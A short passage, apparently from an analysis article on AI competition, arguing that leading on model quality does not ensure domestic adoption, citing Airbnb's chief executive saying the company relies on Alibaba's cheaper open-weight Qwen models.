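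A country with the best model also can't be sure that its own companies will use it. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said that the company relied a lot on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese firm Alibaba, and that it was good, fast and cheap. Airbnb needed a model that was good enough and cost less, not the best one available. Testing whether R1 could match its American rivals on a logic problem would not have shown that.
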